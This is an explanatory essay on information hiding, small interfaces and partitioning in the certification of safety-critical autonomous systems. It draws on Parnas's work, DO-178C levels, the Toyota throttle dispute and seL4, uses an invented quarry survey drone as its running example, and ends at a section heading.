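# Information hiding and small interfaces in the certification of safety-critical autonomous systems

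## What information hiding means and what certification asks

Information hiding is a rule for dividing a system into parts, or modules. Each module hides the details that other modules do not need, and they rely only on a short list of stated facts about it. Software engineers devised the rule to make programs easier to change, but it is also useful in machines that can hurt people. Before an aircraft may enter service, a regulator requires documented evidence that it is safe enough. To produce that evidence, engineers have to work out how each part could fail and how the failure would affect the rest. This should take less work if the parts rely on few facts about one another.

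The question has become more pressing with autonomous systems because the software that chooses their routes and manoeuvres is often too complex to test exhaustively. One response is to keep this software behind a small interface, so that engineers can build the safety evidence around the simpler parts. Hiding information can also lead to worse plans, since the planning software may lack a detail that would have improved them.

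### Two designs for an index program

The rule comes from the computer scientist David Parnas, whose paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) compared two designs for a program that makes an index. The program reads lines of text and forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. For example, "small survey drones" also yields "survey drones small" and "drones small survey". The program then prints all the shifts in alphabetical order, so a reader can find a line under any of its words. Parnas estimated that a good programmer could write it in a week or two, but he treated it as if it were a large project.

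The first design divides the program by processing step. One module reads the input, one makes the shifts, one alphabetises, one prints, and a master control runs them in order. The modules share data through tables in memory. The input module packs the characters four to a machine word and records where each line starts. The later modules read those tables directly, so the programmers of every module must know the layout.

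The second design adds a line storage module, the only module that handles the text in memory. The other modules get characters by calling its functions. For instance, CHAR(r,w,c) returns character c of word w in line r, regardless of how the characters are stored. The circular shifter offers similar functions for the shifted lines. It may store the shifts or compute each character on demand, and the modules that call it work the same way in either case.

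Now suppose that the storage format changes, say to one character per machine word, which saves time on small jobs. In the first design every module has to change. In the second only line storage does. Parnas went through five such decisions:

| Decision that changes | Modules affected, design by steps | Modules affected, design by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
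| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing characters four to a word | Every module | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifts instead of the shifts themselves | Circular shift, alphabetiser, output | Circular shifter |
| Alphabetising the whole list in advance | Alphabetiser and output, at least | Alphabetiser |

In this scheme, a module is a responsibility that a designer assigns to one person or team, who can build and change it as a unit. It need not match a step in the processing. Its secret is the design decision it hides, such as how characters are packed. *The Secret History of Information Hiding* (Parnas, 2002) defines an interface as the set of assumptions that a user may make about a module, which covers much more than a list of functions. For a machine in motion, those assumptions include timing and behaviour on failure. A correctly formatted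 position report that arrives half a second late still breaks the interface if the receiving module relies on fresh data.

The same memoir gives an example, from Parnas's time at Philips in the Netherlands, of what happens when one team relies on another's internal details. Over lunch, a compiler writer asked a database expert what it meant to "open" a file, and the expert drew the layout of a control block on a napkin. The napkin went into a binder, and other members of the compiler team copied it. Months later the database team changed the layout, but nobody updated the napkin. The two products did not work together, and finding out why took some time. This is troubling for safety analysis because the dependency appeared in no design document, so a diagram of the system would have shown the two products as independent.

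The early evidence for the rule was modest. Parnas called his claim that the second design is easier to understand a "subjective judgment". He also ran a class experiment with five modules and about four separately written versions of each, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations. The class tested 25 combinations chosen at random, and all of them eventually ran. This was a fair demonstration that interchangeable modules are possible, though only on a student project.

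Parnas also acknowledged that the second design makes many more function calls and would run much slower if implemented naively, so he proposed tools that would insert the hidden code directly where a program uses it. The two designs could even end up as identical running programs. Hiding of this kind therefore governs what programmers may rely on, but does not by itself stop a faulty module from overwriting another's memory during operation. Preventing that requires a separate mechanism, the partition.

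It is also hard to see what an interface reveals. Parnas called one feature of his own second design an error because it fixed the order of the shifts. No other module needed that order, and fixing it ruled out a version that produced the shifts alphabetically from the start. Thirty years later he described another flaw, which he said only one reader had ever noticed. Every module relied on the data being strings of characters, which ruled out a much faster sorting method that replaces words with numbers.

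### The A-7E flight software

An index program is weak evidence about aircraft software, so Parnas and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory tried information hiding on the flight software of a Navy attack aircraft, the A-7E. *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*, by Parnas, Clements and Weiss, describes the attempt. The existing program computed the aircraft's position and ran the pilot's displays. It barely fitted in its memory and barely met its deadlines, and its structure was best understood "as one big module". The group set out to build a program with exactly the same functions, divided into modules according to the secrets each would hide, so that engineers could compare the two.

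Their working rule was that details likely to change independently belong in separate modules, and that interfaces should contain only assumptions unlikely to change. At the top level this gave three modules. The hardware-hiding module contains the programs that must change when a new device replaces an old one of the same general kind. All angle-of-attack sensors, for example, measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, but they differ in data format, timing and noise. The module presents any of them to the rest of the software as the same "virtual" sensor. The behaviour-hiding module contains the programs that change when the required behaviour changes, such as the rules for which symbols appear on the pilot's head-up display. The software decision module contains choices that the software designers made for themselves, such as algorithms and models of gravity or the atmosphere.

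Below that level, the A-7E was going to need hundreds of modules, whereas earlier attempts at information hiding had produced systems of 5 to 20. A maintainer can find the modules that a change affects by careful inspection when there are 25 or fewer, but the group found this impossible with hundreds. They realised that information hiding "could backfire", because if most maintainers know nothing of the inside of most modules, they have to search through a mass of documents to find the module they must alter.

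The remedy was a module guide, a document of under 30 pages that every implementer had to read. It arranges the modules in a tree and describes each by its secret. Each branch is small enough for the designers to argue convincingly that its submodules cover everything and do not overlap. When the group had tried to work without the guide, some responsibilities ended up in two modules and some in none. In a safety-critical system, a missing responsibility could be the check that a sensor reading is still fresh, which each team assumes another team has written.

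Failure reports are an awkward case for information hiding because the useful facts about a broken part tend to be about its insides. A computer's internal faults are details of hardware that may one day be replaced, so they belong inside the hardware-hiding module. Yet diagnostic data about that hardware has to reach the displays and the people who maintain the aircraft, and any program that uses the data may need revision when the hardware changes. Parnas and colleagues handled this with "restricted" interfaces, marked (R) in the guide. The information is available, but designers limit which programs may use it. The module that tests the computer's memory and its input and output circuits is marked this way.

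The group called their conclusions tentative because they did not yet have a running program. They reported that the guide had stayed stable over several years of use and that new programmers learned the structure quickly from it. In 2002 Parnas wrote that most industrial developers still did not apply the idea. He recalled explaining the advantages of one firm's software structure to a maintainer, who said it was too bad they had changed it.

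### What a regulator wants to see

Certification is a regulator's acceptance, on documented evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. The process is most fully worked out for large aircraft. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes one acceptable way to carry it out. The manufacturer identifies how each of the aircraft's functions could fail, including both loss of the function and wrong operation. It then ranks each failure by its worst effects on the aircraft and on people. The more severe the effects, the rarer the failure must be. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, the worst class of effect, however unlikely that failure is estimated to be.

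Failure probabilities suit parts that wear out, but a software fault is a design mistake that is present from the first flight. The traditional way to find such mistakes is exhaustive testing. The FAA accepts that for highly integrated systems this may be impossible, because nobody can list all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests. The manufacturer may then rely on "development assurance", which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. This work has to be more rigorous when the possible failure is more severe.

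The usual guidance for airborne software is DO-178C, a document from the standards body RTCA that regulators recognised in 2013. SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains that each class of failure severity corresponds to an assurance level, from A for catastrophic failures to E for those with no effect on safety. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, lists how many objectives the developer must meet at each level. The table shows these alongside the probabilities in the FAA guidance.

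| Severity of failure | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour, roughly | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 or less | C | 62 |
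| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 or less | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E | 0 |

*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, clarifies the objectives of DO-178C by reconstructing the standard's implicit argument. At level D, the developer must show that the software's main requirements agree with those of the whole system, and that the finished program meets them and runs properly on its actual computer. The developer must also control every version and show that any partitions in the design hold. Level C adds checks on the program's detailed requirements, architecture and source code, and the tests must exercise every statement. Level B adds coverage of the decisions in the code and requires many of the checks to be independent, so that no one is the only person checking their own work. Level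 A requires more coverage and more independence.

Moving a piece of software from level A down to C removes 9 objectives, while moving it from C to D removes 36. A designer who wants less certification work therefore gains most by getting software out of the top three levels. The count understates the work at levels A and B, though, because requiring independence can make an existing objective take more work without adding a new one.

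Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C depends on a separate safety process to find hazards and turn them into requirements. If that process misses a hazard, level A software can meet every requirement and still be dangerous. Some industries ask for an explicit safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use.

### Safety-critical and mission-critical

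The FAA guidance calls a function "safety-critical" if its failure, when the function is needed, would be catastrophic. Engineers commonly use the term more broadly, for any function whose failure can injure people or destroy the vehicle. A mission-critical function is one whose failure ends the mission. The FAA guidance does not define "mission-critical", perhaps because its severity table classifies failures by harm and lost safety margins, not by whether the mission is completed. Many functions are both safety-critical and mission-critical. For example, an engine failure on a small aircraft ends the trip and may also kill someone.

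A purely mission-critical function can avoid most of the certification work if the manufacturer shows that the equipment, working or broken, does not disturb the systems that safety depends on, for instance by starting a fire. The FAA gives passenger entertainment systems as an example of equipment whose failure should have no effect on safety, so the manufacturer need not prove that they work. A fairly simple written evaluation is enough when the equipment is obviously isolated from those other systems, but if the isolation depends on complex means, the manufacturer may have to carry out a more formal analysis or change the design. The way two pieces of equipment are connected therefore already affects how much evidence a regulator asks for.

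These rules are for large aircraft, and small drones are moving toward lighter regulation. The FAA has proposed a rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's visual line of sight. According to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, it would cover aerial surveying among other uses and would replace traditional certification with an "airworthiness acceptance". Manufacturers would show compliance through industry standards that the FAA has approved. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026. The DO-178C levels are therefore an analogy for a survey drone, though the underlying questions about what can fail and who could get hurt are the same.

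### A survey drone with five modules

Consider an invented drone that surveys a quarry beside a public road. It flies out of its operator's sight, photographs the ground in parallel strips and returns before its battery runs down. Its software has five modules:

| Module | Responsibility | Information it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission planner | Chooses which strips to photograph, in what order, and when to go home | Remaining flight time, strips already photographed, whether the drone is fit to continue | Motor speeds, sensor formats, the exact path between strips |
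| Route planner | Turns the next goal into a path that avoids obstacles and stays inside the permitted area | The goal, a map, the current position and its margin of error, the sharpest turn and steepest climb available | The reason for the goal, motor settings, the photographs |
| State estimator | Combines satellite, inertial and air-pressure readings into position, speed and orientation | The raw readings and the characteristics of each sensor | The goal, the path, the photographs |
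| Flight controller | Turns the path into motor commands many times a second | The path, the latest state estimate and its age, the behaviour of the motors and battery | The map, the list of strips, the sensor formats |
| Camera payload | Takes and stores the photographs | When to start and stop, and the position and time to attach to each picture | The path ahead, the motors, the method of estimating position |

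The mission planner and the route planner are high-level planners, which decide where the drone should go and leave the flying to the flight controller. The state estimator hides which sensors it uses and how it combines them. Its interface might guarantee a fresh estimate every 20 milliseconds with an error of at most two metres, and a warning within 100 milliseconds if it cannot meet those limits. The flight controller hides the motors and the battery, and gives the mission planner a single figure for remaining flight time. One figure may not be enough for good planning.

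If the operator buys a new satellite receiver with a different message format, only the state estimator has to change, provided no other module reads the receiver directly. If the camera payload also reads it, to get coordinates for its pictures, the camera software has to change too. Other modules can be affected even when the format is hidden from them. If the new receiver loses its signal more often near the quarry walls, the estimator may no longer meet its two-metre guarantee, and every module that relies on that guarantee has to be rechecked, even though its data arrive in the same form as before.

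The state estimator and the flight controller are safety-critical because a wrong position or motor command can bring the drone down on the road. The route planner is also safety-critical if nothing else keeps the drone away from obstacles and inside its boundary. Whether the mission planner is safety-critical or only mission-critical depends on how the designer has divided the work. If it alone decides when the battery is low enough to turn back, it is safety-critical, because a fault in it can bring the drone down anywhere. Moving that decision to a simpler module would remove this hazard from the mission planner.

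The camera payload is the drone's counterpart to the entertainment system. If it fails, the flight loses its purpose, but the drone still lands safely. By analogy, its software would be at level E, with no objectives to meet, provided that a faulty camera cannot drain the flight battery or flood a data link that the flight controller uses. The maintenance crew will want the receiver's raw signal strength when they investigate a bad position fix. Signal strength is one of the state estimator's secrets, so the A-7E group would provide it through a restricted interface, open to the maintenance display and closed to the planners.

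## How smaller interfaces reduce the work of safety analysis

Safety engineers have to establish how each module responds to faults in every piece of data it receives from another module. The amount of work therefore depends heavily on how many modules exchange data and how much.

### Counting links and questions

Each of the survey drone's five modules could send data to any of the other four, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 possible one-way links. A restricted design needs only six:

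| From | To | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| Mission planner | Route planner | Next goal |
| Route planner | Flight controller | Path |
| State estimator | Route planner | Position; margin of error |
| State estimator | Flight controller | Time-stamped state estimate; warning that the estimate is unreliable |
| State estimator | Camera payload | Position; time |
| Flight controller | Mission planner | Remaining flight time; status (flying, path finished or unfit to continue) |

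Some information needs no link because engineers can load it before take-off. The camera payload stores the boundaries of the strips and takes pictures whenever its position falls inside one. The route planner stores the limits on how sharply the drone can turn and how steeply it can climb. The mission planner counts a strip as photographed once the flight controller reports that the path is finished. If the camera jams, the fault goes unnoticed and the drone flies the rest of the survey without taking pictures. However, the camera payload sends nothing to any other module, so no faulty message from it can affect them.

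A common method of failure analysis takes the signals one at a time and considers five ways each could fail. It could be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. For the remaining flight time, the answers might look like this:

| Failure | Possible effect | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The mission planner has no basis for deciding when to turn back | Go home after two seconds without a figure |
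| Unwanted | A message left over from a ground test replaces the real figure | Reject messages with a time stamp from before take-off |
| Early | A figure sent before the motors start is too high, because the battery is under no load | Ignore figures until the motors have run for ten seconds |
| Late | The mission planner uses an old figure and overestimates the time left | Subtract the age of the figure |
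| Wrong | If too high, the drone may come down on the road; if too low, it goes home early | Compare the figure with the time since take-off |

If all 20 links existed and each carried two signals, there would be 40 signals and 200 such questions. The restricted design has 10 signals and 50 questions. It also saves work later. When engineers replace the flight controller, they have to reconsider 10 questions about the signals it sends, compared with 40 in the open design. These counts are only a rough guide to hours of work, since a single question about the state estimate may take longer than all five about the time stamp on a photograph.

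The count also has to include data that pass between modules without appearing on the design diagram. *Supporting Modularity in Simulink Models* (Jaskolka, Pantelic and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in Simulink, a popular tool for designing control software in which engineers join blocks with lines. Data can also travel without a line, through paired blocks or a shared data store, so a module's visible ports may show only part of its interface. The paper compares five ways of packaging part of a model and finds that none fully prevents data from crossing the boundary through a shared store.

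### When engineers can analyse modules separately

Suppose each of the drone's five modules can be in 1,000 states. Together they can be in 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ combinations of states, and a computer that checked a million combinations a second would need about 32 years to check them all. If engineers can analyse each module separately, they have to check 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 states plus the interfaces. Real modules have far more states, and many combinations can never occur, so these figures only illustrate the difference between multiplying and adding the numbers of states.

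The saving depends on conditions that are easy to overlook, which John Rushby of the research institute SRI International examined for NASA in *Modular Certification* (2001). He points out that engineers usually define interfaces for normal operation, whereas certification is largely about what happens when things break. In his example, Concorde's tyres normally interact with the rest of the aircraft through the forces on the wheels and the heat they give off after the wheels retract. But a disintegrating tyre can pierce a fuel tank in the wing, which involves neither interface. Rushby concludes that separate certification is infeasible in its most general form, but that it could work for programs that share computers on an aircraft.

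For this to work, a failed program must be able to affect the others only by sending them bad data or by doing its own job badly. The computer needs partitions so that a failed program cannot overwrite the others' memory or use up their processor time. Physical side effects need a separate check. If the drone's camera emits radio noise that drowns out the satellite signal, an analysis of the software interfaces will not reveal it.

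What engineers assume about a neighbouring module must hold even after that module has failed. For example, they can rely on the state estimator to send a warning within 100 milliseconds only if someone has shown that it still does so when its satellite receiver fails. Engineers write such pairs of assumptions and guarantees into contracts.

Rushby's remaining condition is that a failure must not get worse as it spreads, which he calls avoiding a "domino effect". If the state estimator used the flight controller's speed commands to improve its estimate, a poor estimate could cause erratic commands, which would make the next estimate worse. The restricted design rules out this loop because the flight controller sends nothing to the state estimator. It contains another loop, from the mission planner through the route planner and flight controller and back, which engineers have to check.

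### Data coupling and control coupling

Aviation software engineers call these dependencies "coupling". DO-178C distinguishes two kinds, and *A Non-Intrusive Approach for Measuring Data and Control Coupling b/w Software Components* (2024) gives their definitions. Data coupling is a component's dependence on data that it does not exclusively control. Control coupling is the manner or degree in which one component influences the execution of another. The drone's flight controller has data coupling to the state estimator because it uses the estimate. The mission planner has control coupling to the flight controller because the status "unfit to continue" makes the planner run its go-home code.

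Developers must show that their requirements-based tests exercise both kinds of coupling. According to Rapita Systems, this objective applies at levels A to C and requires independence at levels A and B. It is therefore one of the objectives that no longer apply when a designer can move software down to level D.

The previous edition, DO-178B, had a similar objective but gave no measurable way to tell when a developer had done enough. Two Boeing engineers, Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), proposed one in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 2 Handbook*, which they wrote for the FAA. They recommend listing every data item that more than one component uses. For each item, developers find every place where one component sets the value and every place where another uses it, then check that the tests cover every such pair that can occur. A value that three components set and four others read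 can give 12 pairs, compared with one pair for a value with a single writer and a single reader.

Letting several components write the same data also causes a subtler difficulty. The companion *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 2 Report* (2007) describes a cockpit display that shows the aircraft's speed. One function supplies the value on the ground and another supplies it in flight, so the software has to select the right one. If several components share that decision, the logic is visible only at the level of the whole system, but the usual coverage measurements examine one component at a time.

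Chilenski and Kurtz cite a study by Jin and Offutt in which tests aimed at couplings detected more faults, with fewer test cases, than other methods of testing integrated software. This is some evidence for directing tests at interfaces, but it does not show how many defects a designer would avoid by having fewer couplings. Chilenski and Kurtz did not measure cost or effectiveness in their own project.

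### Interfaces in which the sender waits

Control coupling can arise even when a module is only meant to deliver data. The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz distinguishes "elementary" interfaces, in which control flows one way, from "composite" interfaces, in which it flows both ways. In lecture slides, Puschner (2024) gives an example of an elementary interface in which one component writes to a memory that another can read independently. A queue of event messages is a composite interface. In *Component-based design of large distributed real-time systems*, Kopetz (1998) proposed building large systems from nearly autonomous components joined by stable, "control-free" interfaces.

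On the drone, the state estimator could write its latest estimate into memory every 20 milliseconds, for the flight controller to read when it needs to. If the flight controller crashes, the state estimator keeps running, and the route planner and camera payload still receive positions. Suppose a designer tries to make the link more reliable by having the state estimator wait for the flight controller to acknowledge each message. If the flight controller then crashes, the state estimator stops, waiting for an acknowledgement that never arrives, and the route planner and camera payload lose their positions as well.

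Rushby warns against acknowledgements for this reason and recommends that no component let another control its progress. A time limit on the wait would prevent the permanent stop, but engineers would then have to consider what happens when an acknowledgement arrives just after the limit. Acknowledgements are also signals, so adding one for each of the drone's 10 signals would double the questions from 50 to 100 and the one-way links from six to 12.

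The elementary design puts more responsibility on the receiver, because the sender cannot detect whether the data has been read. The flight controller has to check that each estimate is fresh. Rushby mentions an old technique of setting the stored value to zero after reading it, so that the next read shows whether a new value has arrived. Engineers also have to prevent the flight controller from reading an estimate that the state estimator has only half written. For this, avionics programmers use methods such as Simpson's four-slot protocol, which never makes the reader or writer wait but keeps them from using the same storage at the same time.

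This arrangement suits data such as position, where each new value replaces the last. It is less suited to a single command to go home, because losing that command could be dangerous. The mission planner can avoid this problem by writing its current goal repeatedly, so that losing one copy causes only a short delay.

### The dispute over Toyota's throttle software

The throttle software in Toyota's 2005 Camry is a well-documented case of widely shared data. It read sensors on the accelerator pedal and commanded a motor that opened the throttle valve. After drivers complained of cars speeding up on their own, the US road-safety regulator asked NASA to find out whether the electronics could be the cause.

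The software appendix to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* describes one large memory that all the program's tasks could use without restriction. A task is a piece of software that takes turns with others on the processor. The investigators counted 11,528 shared global variables, which are stored values that any part of the program could read or alter. An engineer would have to inspect every task to determine whether each shared item was used correctly.

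Much of this openness seems to have been unnecessary. NASA's breakdown of shared variables by the number of tasks using them adds up to only 1,479, 909 of which were used by only two tasks. One checking tool produced about 8,000 warnings that a variable was visible more widely than it needed to be. Even so, engineers could not assume that no other task used a given variable. Toyota told NASA that it had inspected the accesses by hand, but the investigators found tasks of different priorities using the same variables without the protection that Toyota's coding rules appeared to require.

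None of this established that the software had caused a car to accelerate. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) reports that the team found no proof that the electronics had caused the large throttle openings in drivers' complaints, but adds that this "does not mean it could not occur". The U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement was more reassuring, quoting NASA's lead engineer as saying there was "no evidence" that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations.

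In 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard testimony about global variables in *Bookout v. Toyota*, a case about a crash that killed Barbara Schwarz. Philip Koopman, a software safety expert for the plaintiffs, testified that the ideal number was zero and that five or ten might be acceptable, but "10,000, no, we're done" (District Court of Oklahoma County, *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings*, 2013). Koopman had not seen the source code, because Toyota opposed his request and a judge in related litigation refused it. He relied on summaries by NASA and by Michael Barr, another of the plaintiffs' experts, so his testimony is an expert judgment about their findings and not a separate count.

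Barr's team had studied the code over about 18 months. His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, focused on the variable that held the desired throttle angle. NASA had reported that the software stored multiple copies of throttle variables to protect them, but Barr found no second copy of this one. If a fault changed it, the result would look the same as the driver pressing the pedal. One task, called Task X at the trial, computed the throttle angle and also ran the fail-safe modes, so its failure could disable both. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reported that Barr called it "the kitchen-sink" task because it controlled so many functions. In a vehicle test of such a failure, a car with its cruise control set to 68 miles per hour passed 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

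Barr acknowledged that he could not be completely certain which defect was involved in the crash, but he considered an undetected failure of Task X more likely than not. The jury sided with the plaintiffs and awarded each victim $1.5 million in compensatory damages, according to Barr's account in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). The verdict is compatible with NASA's failure to find proof, because a civil jury only has to decide what is more likely.

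The number of global variables is weak evidence about the cause of the crash. Barr's explanation needs one unprotected variable and one failed task, which could occur in a program with very few globals. Koopman estimated that the software contained about 2,700 major bugs, but he derived this figure from violations of coding rules, so it does not measure the effect of shared data. The case is better evidence of how difficult the software was to analyze, since two expert teams examined it and disagreed about whether one of its most important variables had a backup copy.

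### Few signals with complicated meanings

A designer can make an interface look small without making it simpler. Packing the drone's 10 signals into six messages, one for each link, would cut the count from 50 questions to 30, but it would save the engineers almost no work because each value inside a message could still be wrong on its own. The number of possible values also matters. A status signal with three values can report the wrong one in 3 × 2 = 6 ways. If designers add special cases until it has 20 values, it is still one signal, but it can report the wrong value in 20 × 19 = 380 ways.

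A central hub has a similar weakness. Chilenski and Kurtz describe an aircraft instrument panel whose displays take data from sensors and from one another, so one incorrect value can spread. Sending all the data through a central "mediator" reduces the number of direct connections, but the displays still depend on the same sensors. Engineers have to trace those dependencies through the mediator, which can make verification harder.

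Even a single number can mean different things to two teams. Suppose the team that builds the flight controller defines remaining flight time as the minutes until the battery is empty in still air, but the mission planner's team takes it as the minutes the drone can safely fly in the current wind. The message arrives on time with the number the first team intended, so an engineer who checks only the format and timing will miss the mistake, and the drone runs out of power on the way home.

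For this reason, Chilenski and Kurtz tell engineers to check that the data has the same meaning, as well as the same size and structure, in the sending and receiving components, and that the exchange happens under the right circumstances. For the drone's remaining flight time, the interface document would have to state the assumed wind, the battery reserve and whether the figure allows for landing, so describing this one number may take a page.

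## Partitioning as the enforcement of module boundaries

A module that has failed may violate its interface, however carefully engineers documented it. The drone's camera payload should send nothing to the other modules. But if all five modules share one ordinary memory, a bug could make the camera software write a photograph past the end of its own storage and over the flight controller's copy of the planned path. The drone would then follow coordinates read from image data. An endless loop in the camera software could be just as dangerous, because it would keep the processor busy while the flight controller waits. Both faults affect the flight controller without using any link on the design diagram. To rule out such interference, designers put each module in a partition, a protected share of memory, processor time and communication that other software cannot disturb.

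### One computer per function or one for many

Older airliners had this protection as a by-product of their "federated" architecture, in which each major function, such as the autopilot or flight management, has its own computer. Rushby (1999) explains in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* that a fault in one computer is unlikely to spread because the functions share very little. They do exchange data, but designers can make each function detect and tolerate a faulty source.

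The arrangement uses a lot of hardware. A large transport aircraft of the 1990s could have as many as 50 processors for its major functions, many of them duplicates. It typically had at least four for the primary flight controls, three for the autopilot and two for flight management. Even so, one faulty processor could prevent take-off, because a working processor from another function could not replace it.

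Integrated modular avionics (IMA) puts several functions on shared computers. Any working processor can in principle serve any function, so an airline can put off a repair until the aircraft reaches a major maintenance base. But sharing also means that a faulty function can harm the others in new ways, by monopolising the processor, overwriting their memory or sending commands to their actuators. Rushby attributes the loss of the Clementine spacecraft to a software fault that sent garbage over a shared data link, where an attached device interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters.

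Five separate computers would add weight to the survey drone and shorten its flights, so its modules have to share a processor. The designer then has to recreate in software the separation that an older airliner got from its hardware.

### Rushby's standard

Rushby judges whether a shared computer separates its functions well enough by comparing it with an imaginary system in which every partition has its own processor and peripherals, and every message between partitions travels on a dedicated line. A shared computer meets this "Gold Standard" if it contains faults as well as the imaginary system would. Partitioning therefore has to remove only the danger added by sharing. It doesn't have to keep a function running when its processor fails, since a function with its own computer would be just as vulnerable. Designers deal with hardware failure by running copies of the function on several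 processors.

Engineers at Collins, an avionics manufacturer, suggested a second version because nobody can test software on an imaginary computer. It requires the behaviour and performance of software in one partition to be "unaffected by the software in other partitions". If that holds, the flight controller's team can test the controller on the drone's real computer while the other partitions are empty or contain simple stand-ins that supply the expected data. The results will still be valid once those partitions hold the real modules.

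Taken literally, the second version is too strict for modules that communicate. The flight controller should react when the route planner sends a new path. Rushby acknowledged that the wording needs an exception for intended messages. His workshop slides, *Partitioning and Protection*, also give two grades of protection from a paper by certification authorities. A component is "strictly protected" from another if nothing the other does affects its operation, and "safely protected" if nothing the other does affects its safety properties. If the camera sometimes delays the mission planner by a millisecond, the mission planner is not strictly protected from the camera but may still be safely protected.

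### Memory, time and messages

Most processors contain a memory management unit, a circuit that checks every memory address a program uses against a table of the addresses that program may read and write. Only the kernel, a small program with special privileges, can change the table. When the camera software tries to write outside its own area of memory, the circuit blocks the write and hands control to the kernel. The kernel also saves and restores the processor's internal registers each time it switches partitions, so that one module's intermediate results do not end up in another module's calculations.

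Some devices bypass this check. A camera may well copy its pictures into memory without going through the processor, because that is faster, and on some computers such transfers also bypass the memory management unit. Rushby suggests limiting the addresses the device can physically reach, for instance by cutting or hard-wiring some of its address lines. Designers can also replace the memory management unit with checks inserted into the program, which ran about 4% slower in one reported case. However, these checks offer little protection if a stray particle flips a bit in an address after the check has run.

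Processor time needs its own protection, and the simplest method is a fixed timetable. In every 20 milliseconds, the drone's kernel might give the state estimator 5 milliseconds, the flight controller 4, the route planner 6, the mission planner 2 and the camera payload 3. If the mission planner gets stuck in a loop, a timer returns control to the kernel after 2 milliseconds, and the flight controller still runs on schedule.

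A fixed timetable is predictable but wasteful. A message that reaches the route planner just after its turn has ended must wait 14 milliseconds for the planner's next turn, even if the mission planner has finished early and the processor is idle. The kernel could instead run the most urgent task first, which is more flexible but much harder to verify. In 1997, communication between the Mars Pathfinder lander and its rover suffered breakdowns because a scheduling flaw made an urgent task wait for a less urgent one that held a resource it needed. Rushby points out that the lander's developers had not used a well-understood remedy available in its operating system.

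Even with a fixed timetable, other partitions can take some of a module's processor time. If the camera interrupts the processor during the flight controller's turn to signal that a picture is ready, the kernel must spend time handling the interrupt, and a broken camera might interrupt constantly. The kernel can instead hold such interrupts until the camera's turn. Partitions must also avoid waiting for one another's replies, just as the state estimator should not wait for acknowledgements.

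When partitions on a single processor pass data through shared memory, each pair needs its own area. If the state estimator and the mission planner both wrote messages for the route planner to the same area, either could overwrite the other's message.

Computers that share a data bus need a further safeguard, because a faulty one might transmit constantly and block the others' messages, which engineers call a "babbling idiot" failure. The usual defence is a bus guardian, a separate device with its own copy of the timetable that connects its computer to the bus only when that computer is due to transmit. The guardian has to fail independently of the computer it guards, which is hard to arrange. In one design that Rushby examined, the Time-Triggered Architecture, the guardian took its clock signal from the computer. An error in the computer's timing would therefore also affect the guardian,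 and the computer could transmit at the wrong moment, though only for short periods before the guardian detected that incoming messages were missing and shut the computer off.

### ARINC 653 and the separation kernel

ARINC 653 is the main industry standard for partitioned avionics software. It defines the calls an application uses to request operating system services, so a supplier can write a program once and move it between conforming computers. It also describes how the system integrator assigns each partition its memory and its time windows in a repeating schedule, and how partitions exchange data through ports. A sampling port holds only the latest value, while a queuing port keeps messages in order. Health-monitoring services define what should happen when a partition fails.

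The developer must show separately that a particular operating system, on a particular processor, keeps partitions apart, because conforming to the standard does not prove it. Rushby complained in 1999 that the standard covered only the mechanics of the calls and left the harder problem of fault tolerance to the applications, and that engineers could therefore seldom reuse software from one function in another.

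Separation is harder to prove when more software can break it. In a conventional design, all partitions rely on one large operating system, and a bug anywhere in it may let a fault spread from one partition to another. A separation kernel contains little more than the code that keeps partitions apart and passes permitted messages between them. Other services, such as file storage, run inside the partitions, so a bug in the camera's file system affects only the camera's partition. Partitions that manage a shared device are an exception. If two modules store data on the same memory card, engineers have to trust the software that keeps their files apart almost as much as they trust the kernel.

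The best-known kernel of this general type is seL4, which is more flexible than a traditional separation kernel and has about 10,000 lines of C. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes what seL4's developers have proved about it, using a computer program to check every step. The central theorem is that everything the kernel's code can do agrees with an abstract specification. Other theorems establish that a component can never gain more access than the system's policy allows, and that it can change only the data the policy lets it change. Another establishes that no component in a suitably configured system can learn about another without permission.

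These theorems have gaps that matter for a vehicle. The secrecy proof doesn't cover information that leaks through timing. The theorem about changing data does not by itself guarantee that the flight controller gets processor time when it needs it. That also requires a sound schedule and a limit on how long kernel operations can take. Researchers have worked out this limit for seL4 in separate studies.

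### Different assurance levels on one processor

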